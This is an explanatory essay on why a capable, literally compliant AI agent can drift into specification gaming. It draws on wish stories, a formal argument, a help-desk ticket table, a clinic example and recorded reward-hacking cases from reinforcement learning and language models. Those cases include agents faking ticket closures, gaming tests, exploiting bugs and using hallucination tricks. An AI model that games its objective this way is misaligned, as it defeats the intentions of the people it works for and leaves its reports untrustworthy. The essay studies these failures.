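# Why literal compliance by a capable AI agent can turn into specification gaming

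## Literal compliance, predictability and the wish stories

An AI agent is a program that takes a task in words, then chooses and carries out actions to complete it, such as editing files, running code or moving a robot arm. The person who writes the task may want the agent to follow the literal wording or to do what the writer had in mind, and the two sometimes differ. According to an old argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, following the literal wording makes only weak agents more predictable. A capable agent finds ways to satisfy the wording that the writer never considered, and it may choose one of them. The argument challenges the common intuition that a literal agent is more predictable because the task description already specifies everything it will do. Norbert Wiener (1960) made a version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical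 Consequences of Automation*, when the best learning machines played checkers, and illustrated it with stories about magic.

### The terms

Literal compliance means satisfying the words of an instruction without adding what its author probably meant. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the AI company's manual for its Claude models, gives the example of a programmer who asks Claude "can you suggest some changes". Claude sometimes lists suggestions and leaves the code alone, when the programmer may have wanted it edited. The intention is what the author wanted, including conditions left unsaid. Someone who asks a friend to pick up milk on the way home intends the friend to pay for it, though the request doesn't mention paying.

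A satisfying action is any course of action that makes the text of an instruction true, and most instructions have many. Suppose an office manager writes, "Get the number of open complaints to zero by Friday." Staff could resolve every complaint, mark them all as resolved without reading them, move them to a category with a different name, or delete the database. An executor's strength is its ability to both think of such actions and carry them out. A database administrator has many available, while a temp whose account only allows answering customers and closing cases the customers agree are settled has few.

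*Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Ariel Conn, 2016) draws a similar contrast using household robots. A Roomba vacuum cleaner follows a procedure that its designers expect to work most of the time, but it will smear a kitten's mess across the living room carpet. A much smarter robot, asked for a tasty high-protein dinner by an owner who forgot to buy meat, might cook the cat. Anyone who knows the Roomba's procedure could predict the smearing, but to predict what the smarter robot might do, the owner would have to think of the cat as a possible ingredient.

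Optimization pressure is how hard an agent searches for the option that scores best on its goal. A traveller who compares ten thousand itineraries and takes the cheapest applies far more of it than one who books the first acceptable flight, and is more likely to end up leaving at four in the morning with two changes. Price here is a proxy, a stated or measured goal that stands in for what the traveller wants, which is a decent trip at a fair cost.

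*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its everyday example is a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies a classmate's answers. Read strictly, the definition also covers Claude's list of suggestions, but the term fits more naturally where an agent has found a shortcut, as the student has.

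An agent can also be predictable in three separate ways. A person can know in advance that it will satisfy the text, how it will do so, and what the side effects will be. The office manager who hands the complaints to the database administrator can be nearly certain that the count will read zero on Friday but have very little idea how that will happen.

### The case for literal agents

If an agent adds nothing to its instruction, the author, a colleague or an auditor can read everything that matters about its behaviour beforehand. An agent that guesses the author's intention also acts on that guess, which nobody else can read. A literal agent's failures are also easier to handle. When it does something unwelcome, a sentence in the instruction allowed it or a sentence was missing, and editing the wording fixes the problem, much as programmers fix ordinary software by finding the faulty line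 and changing it.

Developers of language models have recommended literal models on these grounds. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1, released in 2025, to follow instructions more literally than its predecessors, which had inferred intent more freely. *Using GPT-4.1* tells developers that if the model does something unexpected, one firm clarifying sentence is "almost always sufficient" to correct it. In OpenAI's own testing, adding three short reminders to the prompt (keep going until the problem is solved, use tools instead of guessing, plan before each step) raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by close to 20%.

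Anthropic made a similar case in 2026. *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes a model that does not carry an instruction over from one item to the next or infer requests the user never made. A user who wants the same formatting in every section has to write "every section". Anthropic counts this as an advantage for carefully tuned prompts, structured data extraction, and "pipelines where you want predictable behavior".

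When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that old prompts might give unexpected results, because earlier models had read instructions loosely or skipped parts of them and the new one took them literally. The guide to Opus 4.8 gives an example from code review. If a prompt includes "only report high-severity issues" or "be conservative", the model may study the code as thoroughly as before, find the bugs, and then leave out any it judges to fall below the prompt's threshold. Recall, the share of real bugs that it reports, can fall even though it has become better at finding them.

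This failure fits the case for literal agents fairly well, because its cause is visible in the prompt and a user surprised by it needs to change only a few sentences. Anthropic suggests telling the model to report everything, with a confidence level and an estimated severity for each finding, and filtering the findings later.

In data extraction, formatting and bug reports, the text comes close to naming the steps, so the actions that satisfy it are few and similar. Developers now also give models work where the instructions name an outcome instead. For unsupervised work, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises specifying the outcome, stating which decisions need the user's input, and giving the model room to make reasonable assumptions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends explaining the reason for a request, but also warns that the model occasionally does things nobody requested,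 such as drafting an email, which a defender of literal agents can fairly cite as a drawback of letting a model go beyond its instructions. Still, when an instruction names an outcome, even the most literal reader has to choose how to reach it, and most of the wish stories are about that choice.

### Midas and the fixed rule

King Midas asks that anything he touches turn to gold, and soon his food and drink do too. Krakovna and colleagues use the myth to introduce specification gaming. It shows how granting a wish literally can defeat its intention, but it is much weaker as a story about predictability.

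Midas's gift involves no choice of means, because it follows a fixed rule that whatever he touches becomes gold. He could have worked out the consequences by listing the things he would touch that day, including bread. He could therefore have known that the gift would satisfy his wish, how it would do so, and what side effects it would have, but he didn't think ahead. The story also has the features that defenders of literal agents like, since the trouble came from the word "anything" and a narrower wish would have avoided it.

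Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, uses the Midas myth to make a larger claim. He told Conn that the robot "has some objective and pursues it brilliantly", and that disaster follows because the objective is wrong. Nothing in the myth pursues an objective brilliantly, so Russell's diagnosis fits Midas less well than his remedy does. A good robot, he suggests, would have asked whether the king meant his food, drink and relatives too, and would have offered to convert only the objects he pointed at while saying a magic word. Russell treats a request as evidence of what a person wants, not the final truth about it. His work on assistance games, in which a machine learns a person's goal by watching what the person does, starts from the same view.

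### Wiener's literal-minded magic

Wiener was arguing against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics nobody had foreseen. He added that a machine may work so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished.

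The Sorcerer's Apprentice illustrates the point about speed. A boy makes a broom carry water in his master's absence, does not know how to stop it, and is close to drowning when the master returns. In Wiener's industrial version, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The broom carries water and the factory makes bottles as expected, but the quantity surprises the boy and the owner because their instructions have no stopping condition and they notice too late.

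Later writers treated the broom as an agent that chooses its actions. Nate Soares (2017) used "fill a cauldron" as the sample task in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk he gave at Google as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He told the magazine Nautilus that the trouble in Disney's *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice, is that the broom does its task "all too well"; it never rebels or acquires a will of its own. Suppose that the broom maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full. The cauldron might have a slow leak, or the broom might have misjudged the water level, so one more bucket always raises the probability a little, and the broom never has a reason to stop. Such a broom also has a reason to look for something better than buckets, and then the apprentice can no longer predict how it will fill the cauldron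 either.

Among the stories Wiener retells, "The Monkey's Paw" by W. W. Jacobs is the clearest example of a wish granted by harmful means. A man who owns a wish-granting talisman wishes for £200 without specifying where the money should come from. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company, while admitting no responsibility, is sending £200 as consolation.

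Wiener presents all his tales as cases of literal-minded magic, but one is about hostility, which is a different problem. In this tale, from the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman breaks the seal that imprisons a genie and finds that the genie has vowed to destroy him. The genie has not misread a wish. To state the difference formally, let A be the set of satisfying actions, V(a) the value of action a to the wisher, and S(a) its score on the stated goal.

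- A malicious genie picks the action in A with the lowest V.
- An indifferent optimizer picks the action in A with the highest S, and V plays no part in the choice.

The monkey's paw could be malicious or indifferent. A malicious paw would kill the son because that hurts the father most, and an indifferent one because a company's consolation payment was the easiest source of £200. A wisher who knows that a genie is malicious can at least expect the worst reading of every wish. An indifferent optimizer does harm only where the harm raises its score or makes no difference to it, so it will grant many wishes safely, which tells the wisher little about the next one. The argument about AI agents depends only on indifference, though some people mistake it for a claim that machines will turn against their owners, as the genie turned against the fisherman.

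Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they need to make sure beforehand that the goal they give it is the one they want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". His gravest example is a machine that learns to wage war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, even a machine without malice may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

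### The outcome pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky tells a wish story in which a device with no mind grants the wishes. The device, called the Outcome Pump, is a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so the user only experiences a history in which it did. Yudkowsky sorts genies into three kinds: those that can safely receive the wish "do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, and those without much power or intelligence. The Outcome Pump is of the second kind.

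The user can also set a different reset probability for each outcome, which Yudkowsky calls the future function. If an outcome x has ordinary probability p(x) and reset probability r(x), the user will see it with probability

P(x) = p(x)(1 − r(x)) / Σ p(y)(1 − r(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y. Take a fair coin with a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails. The two terms are 0.5 × 0.01 and 0.5 × 0.99, so the odds move from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. A user who wants as much as possible of something makes the reset probability fall as the amount rises, and does not need to know how much is attainable.

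The user in the story sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with an aged mother inside. The pump cannot take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph of the mother, which the pump's scanners match to her body. The user then sets the future function so that the chance of a reset falls as her distance from the centre of the building increases. The gas main explodes and throws her broken body away from the centre. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any history in which the user presses it is almost certain to reset, but a burning beam crushes the user before the user can reach it. The button was meant to register regret but detects only a press, so the user's regret does not trigger a reset.

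The wish in the story was reasonable. A human rescuer told to "get my mother out of the building" would never think of blowing it up, and the sentence seems safe because the speaker never thinks of it either. Midas could have predicted his ruin from the rule that everything he touched would turn to gold, but the pump's user would have had to search through the ways a body can move away from a building. People do not search among plans that they would find horrible.

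Yudkowsky's verdict that no wish is safe with such a device is too strong as stated, because the formula still weights each outcome by its ordinary probability p(x). Suppose firefighters had a one in ten chance of bringing the mother out, and a gas main explosion had a one in a million chance of throwing her clear. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if its chance of escaping a reset is more than 100,000 times that of the rescue. A future function that rises gently with distance would most probably have produced a fire crew, while one that rises steeply produces the explosion. The danger depends on optimization pressure as well as wording, and the same goal with less pressure can be fairly harmless.

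Yudkowsky also concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The user wants the mother alive, unburned and not terrified, would reluctantly accept the death of the family dog to save her, and has views on many other trade-offs that no one would think to list. In May 2024 he added a note to the essay because people were citing it as a prediction that superintelligent machines would fail to understand human values. He replied that the example contains no AI and that his subject was the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of their shortest complete description. That length matters for the goals someone would have to give a machine, but it doesn't limit what the machine could understand or predict.

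The note limits what readers can conclude from the story. The pump cannot understand requests at all, so its failure is not evidence that language models misread them. For the same reason, a language model that correctly explains why nobody should blow up the building does not refute the essay. The wish stories also cannot settle the separate question of whether an agent that understands the intention will act on it.

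### The argument in steps

Without the magic, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many courses of action make the text of an ordinary instruction true, and its author has thought of only some of them.
2. A weak executor can find and carry out only a few of these satisfying actions, mostly the ones the author expected.
3. A stronger executor can find and carry out more of them, including some that the author never considered.
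4. An agent that optimizes does not choose among them at random. It selects the one that scores best on the stated goal, and such selection favours extreme options.
5. The author cannot foresee which option will win, or what else it will bring about.
6. So, as capability grows, literal compliance stops being predictable. The author still knows that the agent will satisfy the text, but no longer knows by what means or with what side effects.

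The complaints example makes the first premise hard to dispute, at least for instructions that name a result. The second premise explains why the intuition in favour of literal agents is so common. Most people's experience of literal obedience comes from thermostats, spreadsheets and vacuum cleaners, which have almost no options. Krakovna and colleagues state the second and third premises together for learning algorithms. They write that if the specification is even slightly wrong, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm that cannot find that solution ends up closer to what the designer wanted. They present this as a possibility and don't say how often it happens.

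The argument needs premise 4 as well as premise 3. An agent could know many ways to empty the complaints list and still choose the most ordinary one, in which case its extra knowledge would cause no harm. The argument therefore needs an agent that selects hard for a score, and it needs the best-scoring options to be unusual. Russell's general reason for expecting them to be unusual is that an optimizer tends to set the variables its objective leaves out to extreme values.

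Yudkowsky supports premise 5 with a case from biology. Some early biologists held that if selection favoured groups with small populations, individual animals would evolve to restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had thought only of the solutions they would have used themselves. However, the case supports a weaker claim than "cannot", because cannibalism is an obvious way to meet the criterion in hindsight, and a more suspicious reader might have predicted it. An author may also foresee the general type of a bad solution without being able to list the instances, or may ask the agent for its plan before it acts.

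A defender of literal agents can therefore challenge the argument at several premises. Limiting how hard the agent searches weakens premise 4, and making its plans visible in advance weakens premise 5. The remedy closest to present practice weakens premise 1 by writing instructions that name the steps, so that few actions satisfy them. But the author then has to find the steps, which is much of what people want a capable agent to do. Wiener saw the same difficulty in the wish for a slave who is both clever and obedient, and thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Naming the steps takes little work for a task like extracting dates from invoices, but an author who could name them all for an instruction such as "make this program run faster" would hardly need the agent.

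## How a stronger agent finds more ways to satisfy the same words

Two of the argument's premises are about what agents can do, and set notation makes them easier to check. Let S be the set of satisfying actions (called A in the comparison of genies above), and let R(c) be the set of actions that an agent of capability c can both think of and carry out. A literal agent that completes its task must take an action that is in both sets, S ∩ R(c).

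The instruction's text and the state of the world determine S, while the agent's capability c determines R(c). The overlap between S and R(c) can therefore change even when the text stays the same. If a stronger agent can do everything a weaker one can, raising c can add actions to the overlap but can't remove any.

Some satisfying actions also meet the conditions that the author left unsaid. These form a smaller set, G, of actions that the author intends or would at least accept. An instruction works well for a particular agent when every satisfying action it can reach belongs to G. This can be because the author chose the words carefully or because the agent is too weak to reach the rest of S, and someone who only watches the agent work can't tell which. A manager could give a weak agent the same instruction a thousand times, get acceptable results every time, and still learn nothing about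 the satisfying actions it can't reach.

### Eight ways to clear the tickets

In a fuller version of the earlier complaints example, the head of a software company's help desk writes, "Bring the number of open support tickets to zero by Friday." A weak agent can read tickets, write replies, merge duplicates, and close a ticket once the customer confirms the problem is gone. A moderately strong agent can also change the status of any ticket, or of all tickets at once. A strong agent can do all this, write code, and edit the company's product, website and reporting software.

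| Satisfying action | Intended? | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer each ticket and close it when the customer confirms | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Merge duplicates, then answer the tickets that remain | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Close all unanswered tickets | No | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Mark every ticket "on hold", a status outside the count | No | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Repair the software fault behind most tickets, then answer the rest | Yes | | | ✓ |
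| Switch off the intake form, then answer the backlog | No | | | ✓ |
| Change the report so that no ticket counts as open | No | | | ✓ |
| Delete the ticket database | No | | | ✓ |
| **Intended share of reachable actions** | | **2 of 2 (100%)** | **2 of 4 (50%)** | **3 of 8 (38%)** |

An observer using only this list to guess the agent's method in advance would be right half the time for the weak agent, a quarter of the time for the middling agent and an eighth of the time for the strong one, though all three agents would report zero on Friday.

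The percentages depend on how the actions are divided. A strict reader could say that changing the report leaves the tickets open, and removing that row would make the strong agent's share three in seven. Splitting "answer each ticket" into a friendly version and a brisk one would raise the intended share for every agent. In general, the share falls when a smaller proportion of the satisfying actions an agent gains are intended than of those it already had. Of the four actions that only the strong agent can reach, one is intended. If three had been intended, its share would have risen to five in eight.

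We have reason to expect a fall, at least for an agent that starts out like the weak one here. The manager also wants customers to get help, new customers to be able to report problems, the records to be kept and the report to be accurate. The weak agent meets all these conditions because it can't break them. The manager never wrote them down, so only the agent's limits enforce them, and each new ability removes one of those limits. If the manager then gives the strong agent the same sentence, neither the wording nor the agent's limits will enforce the conditions.

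In practice c depends on an agent's tools and permissions as well as its intelligence. The Schneier on Security essay *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* stresses the role of the harness, the ordinary code that connects a language model to a browser, a command line or a bank account. In its example, the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. While he was away, the model opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the bug and started a local web server to collect measurements. It found the bug and did nothing harmful, but few people making that request would have had all those steps in mind.

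### Why more words do not close the set

Writing down each missing condition removes some actions from S, but to shrink S all the way to G, the author would have to state everything that a human reader normally supplies. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores illustrated the difficulty in a 1980s book. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first looks and can't see any. The second explains that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

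The answer is true but useless in most kitchens. Adding words to the question, such as "water to drink", doesn't fix the problem in general. Meaningness, a website on how people reason and make sense of things, shows why. Someone in a biochemistry laboratory who is storing a chemical that traces of water would spoil needs to hear about the eggplant. A thirsty person at home might be content if "yes" referred to weak lemonade. The same sentence has a different G in each case because G depends on the speaker's purpose and surroundings, and nobody can list in advance every feature of a situation that might matter. The added words also rely on unstated background. If the manager adds that the agent must "resolve" each ticket, a reader still has to know whether a refund counts as resolving it.

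John McCarthy (1986), one of the founders of AI research, defended formal methods against the book, though he especially liked the refrigerator question. He granted that some of the book's examples caused problems for earlier formalizations. He thought that handling them would require considerably extending non-monotonic reasoning, logic in which new information can overturn a conclusion, and perhaps formalizing context. If this succeeded, a machine could work out which kind of water the speaker meant, but it would be adding something to the words, which a literal agent by definition does not do.

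Defenders of literal agents can argue more convincingly that a text doesn't need to be complete, as long as it excludes the bad actions that a particular agent can take. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a robot that moves a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place within a certain time, with the mug and everything around it unbroken. The designer might write a formula that rewards keeping some distance from other objects and penalizes slowness or a wrong final position. That formula may be good enough for an arm that can reach only one table, but a robot that can also open doors and climb stairs would need more conditions. Rudner and Toner expected specification problems to "begin to bite" as machines took on complex tasks in complex surroundings.

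### Recorded cases

Most of the early evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The reward replaces the written instruction, and S is the set of behaviours that score well.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route and get none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

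*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such anecdotes, points out that the boat would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been arranged slightly differently or the lagoon had been absent. The problem came from the scoring rule and the map together, so somebody who studied only the rule would have missed it. The case shows that a high-scoring behaviour can be very different from the intended one. OpenAI described only one agent, so we can't tell from this case whether a weaker one would have finished the race.

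Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down. To rule this out, the reward also needed to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. In another example, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designer had assumed that the simulator's physics would make the robot walk in order to move, but a bug let it slide instead.

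Programs that evolve solutions, by copying and varying candidates and keeping those with the best scores, produce similar results. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, report on a system that repaired faulty software by evolving new versions until they passed a set of tests. The system made a broken sorting program return an empty list, which passed because the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and an empty list has nothing out of order. Another system designed a set of lenses that met every formal requirement and outperformed two families of supposedly optimal designs by a factor of two, but one of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues explain that experts often don't write scoring rules that exclude such solutions because the solutions seem too ridiculous to consider.

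The omitted knowledge can matter outside a simulator too. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, a program learned to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. It kept the plasma stable by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that it had found a new control strategy but asked the researchers not to use it again. The researchers then shrank R(c) by taking those coils out of the program's control, and retrained it.

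These collections show what can happen but not how often, because their editors asked for surprises and people don't submit cases where the agent simply did what was intended. They also seldom compare a weak agent with a strong one on the same task, which is the comparison needed to show that capability makes a difference.

One experiment with the dungeon game NetHack comes closer. The software rewards an agent when its character stands next to the Oracle, who lives deep in the dungeon. An agent trained on this reward alone made no useful progress. *Motif* (2023) describes a second agent that was also rewarded for events that a language model judged to be signs of progress. This agent succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. Eating the mold causes hallucinations that make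 monsters look like other characters. The agent then stayed beside a monster, without attacking it, until it looked like the Oracle and the software recorded a success.

The weaker agent never found this trick, which fits the argument. But the extra rewards changed the second agent's objective as well as its abilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

### A sweep of capability

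Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the comparison directly in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by varying "optimization power", which they define as "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to". A policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations. Despite the similar name, optimization power is closer to R(c) than to optimization pressure, which also includes how hard an agent selects for its score.

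"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) covers four simulated settings: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these settings and paired each with a "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted. They trained agents on the proxies and measured how well the agents did on the true rewards. Mostly they varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the setting. In some tests they instead varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

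In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly, at a network size where the agent began to behave differently. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions.

Their clearest example is a highway with an on-ramp, where the agent controls some of the cars and a model of human driving controls the others. The designer wants a short average commute but uses high average speed as the proxy. Agents with small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose, for illustration, that nine cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and a tenth is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 25, the average speed is 25. If it stays on the ramp, the average is (9 × 30 + 0) / 10 = 27. Stopping the car therefore gives a higher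 average speed, but its passengers never finish their commute.

The set model helps explain why such shifts can be sudden. As c rises, the overlap may gain actions a few at a time, but an agent that picks by score changes its behaviour only when one of the new actions scores higher than its current best. Its behaviour before that point gives little warning, and Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends won't catch every case. Checking that the proxy usually rises and falls with the true reward would not have been enough either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases, including some where the agents went on to game the proxy.

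Pan and colleagues built these proxies to be flawed, so five cases in nine does not estimate how often proxies fail. Two of the five also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the insulin case, larger networks protected the patient's health better, and this counts as a failure only because the true reward was the cost of treatment to a low-income patient. In the COVID-19 case, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It did worse on the true reward because restrictions without visible illness are politically damaging. The other three cases, all from the traffic simulations, are stronger evidence for the argument.

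### What else a larger reach contains

In the remaining four cases, larger networks did not lower the true reward. One proxy in Riverraid, a game about flying a plane over a river and shooting enemies, rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the ordinary game score, which a player normally raises by shooting. Agents with larger networks shot less, but they flew so much better that they survived longer, passed more checkpoints and earned more points. But some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running.

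A stronger agent also finds good solutions that its designers never considered. In one example from Lehman and colleagues, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to cope with injuries, so they had a program search for the fastest gait for every possible pattern of foot contact, including the pattern in which no foot touches the ground. They thought that one was impossible, but the program found a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it in 2016, in a game it went on to win. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, and the rules define winning exactly. S and G were therefore practically the same set, so every way of winning that the program found was welcome, however far it searched.

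The NetHack experiment shows that an agent's reach alone does little to determine how it will satisfy a task. When the researchers counted only successes in which the agent was not hallucinating, the same method still performed well, though it succeeded less often. In another test, they kept the original task but reworded the prompt for the language model that supplied the extra rewards, with almost no change in meaning. The agent trained with the reworded prompt learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the real Oracle.

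Weakness doesn't reliably prevent specification gaming. The robot arm flipped the Lego block because flipping is easier than stacking, and a less skilful arm might have managed only the flip. Similarly, a help-desk agent that knows nothing about the product but has a "close all" button can satisfy its instructions only by closing tickets without answering them. Its intended share is zero, and would rise if the agent learned to answer questions. The intended share in the ticket example began at 100% only because that weak agent could do only the honest work.

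Recent results on language models are mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models gamed software tests less than weaker ones did. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training models to reason raised their rate of gaming by 32% to 170% in four pairs of models.

A growing R(c) therefore makes gaming possible but does not cause it. In the ticket example, only the strongest of the three agents can repair the fault behind most of the tickets, which is probably the best thing anyone could do for the customers. It is also the only one that can delete the database. The two actions are equally good if the only measure is the number of open tickets on Friday.

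## Why optimization picks extreme ways of satisfying the words

Unlike Friday's ticket count, most goals give an optimizer a reason to prefer one plan to another, and it often favours unusual plans. Russell (2014) explained why in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge.org. If an outcome has n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, an optimizing system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result.

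Suppose a landlord tells a building's control system to make the heating bill as small as possible. The system can always save a little more by lowering the temperature in the flats, and the objective gives the tenants' comfort no weight, so the system turns the heating off. The objective also leaves out the colour of the stairwell, but the system leaves the colour alone because changing it would not lower the bill. Russell's claim is that optimizers "often" set omitted variables to extreme values, which allows for exceptions like this one. An omitted variable goes to an extreme when it competes with something the objective includes.

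Yudkowsky calls the resulting pattern edge instantiation. The online encyclopedia entry *Edge instantiation*, on Arbital, illustrates it with Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making people smile and to teach them that goal with pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill everything within its reach with microscopic smiley faces. The objective counts smiles regardless of their size, and halving the width of the faces makes room for eight times as many.

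Ambiguity causes more trouble when an agent optimizes. Many things count as a smile, and an agent that picked one at random might well pick an ordinary one. An agent that picks the highest-scoring option will choose an extreme one if it scores higher, no matter how many ordinary ones there are. In the support-ticket example, the strong agent's intended share of 38% would be its chance of acting acceptably only if it chose at random. Arbital presents, as a hypothesis, the general claim that most goals anyone might write down have a weird maximum.

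### Goals that an agent can only pass or fail

An all-or-nothing goal can still lead an agent to an extreme plan. Suppose an agent scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. A fifth bucket adds nothing to the score, but like Soares's broom, the agent still has a reason to make success more certain. Pouring four buckets and shutting down might succeed with probability 0.999. Building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one breaks or somebody removes some water, might raise the probability to 0.9999. As Arbital points out, 0.9999 is more than 0.999, so a maximizer builds the copies and floods the room.

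The difference amounts to one extra success in about 1,100 attempts. No owner would accept a flooded workshop in exchange, but the agent does because its objective includes no penalty for the flood. If the objective subtracted even 0.001 for the damage, the penalty would exceed the gain of 0.0009, and the agent would stop at four buckets. A pass-or-fail goal removes the reward for extra water, but it leaves out the floor and the furniture, so Russell's point still applies to them.

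A designer could instead build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose chance of success is at least 0.999. Flooding the room also meets this standard, so the agent's choice depends on how it searches for plans. According to Arbital, if any step of the search maximizes something, that step can favour the extreme plan. For instance, a component that saves disk space might propose "keep pouring" because it takes less space to store than "pour four buckets, check the level and stop".

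So a satisficer can flood the room, but the example gives little reason to think it usually would. A satisficer that considered ordinary plans first would fill the cauldron and stop. Agents called quantilizers rely on much the same idea. They choose at random from the better-scoring part of a set of ordinary plans.

### Twelve hours at a clinic

The harm from an omission depends on how hard the agent optimizes. Suppose a clinic has twelve staff hours a day to divide among treating patients, keeping records and cleaning. The first hour spent on each is worth more than the fifth, so let the true value of the day be √a + √b + √c, where a, b and c are the hours for treatment, records and cleaning. The manager asks for as much treatment and record-keeping as possible without mentioning cleaning, so the agent scores each plan as √a + √b.

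| Hours for treatment, records, cleaning | Stated score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Cutting cleaning from six hours to four raises both the stated score and the true value. Further cuts keep raising the stated score, so the agent continues until no cleaning is left. The day is then worth less than it was at the start. An extra hour on an activity that already has x hours adds about 1/(2√x) to the true value. At (3, 3, 6), moving time from cleaning to treatment gains about 0.29 per hour and loses about 0.20. At (4, 4, 4) the gain equals the loss, and at (5, 5, 2) the same move gains 0.22 and loses 0.35.

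Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved general results about cases like this. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot's objective includes only J < L of them. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together, and the robot keeps raising its score towards the maximum. Their first theorem shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible level. They note that this outcome may not be bad. In the clinic, for instance, the lowest level is zero hours of cleaning, which loses only the √c term.

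Their second theorem identifies when the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every number u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a compact set.) Under this condition, optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually takes the person below any given level of value, provided that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

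Replacing the square roots with logarithms turns the clinic into such a case. The true value is now ln a + ln b + ln c, and the last term falls without limit as cleaning approaches zero, as it might if infections would eventually close the clinic. An even split still gives the highest true value, 4.16. With 0.02 hours of cleaning and the rest divided equally, the stated score is 3.580 and the true value is −0.33. With 0.002 hours, the stated score is 3.583 and the true value is −2.63. This cut in cleaning raises the score by 0.003 and lowers the true value by 2.3, and the agent would keep making such cuts for as long as it could.

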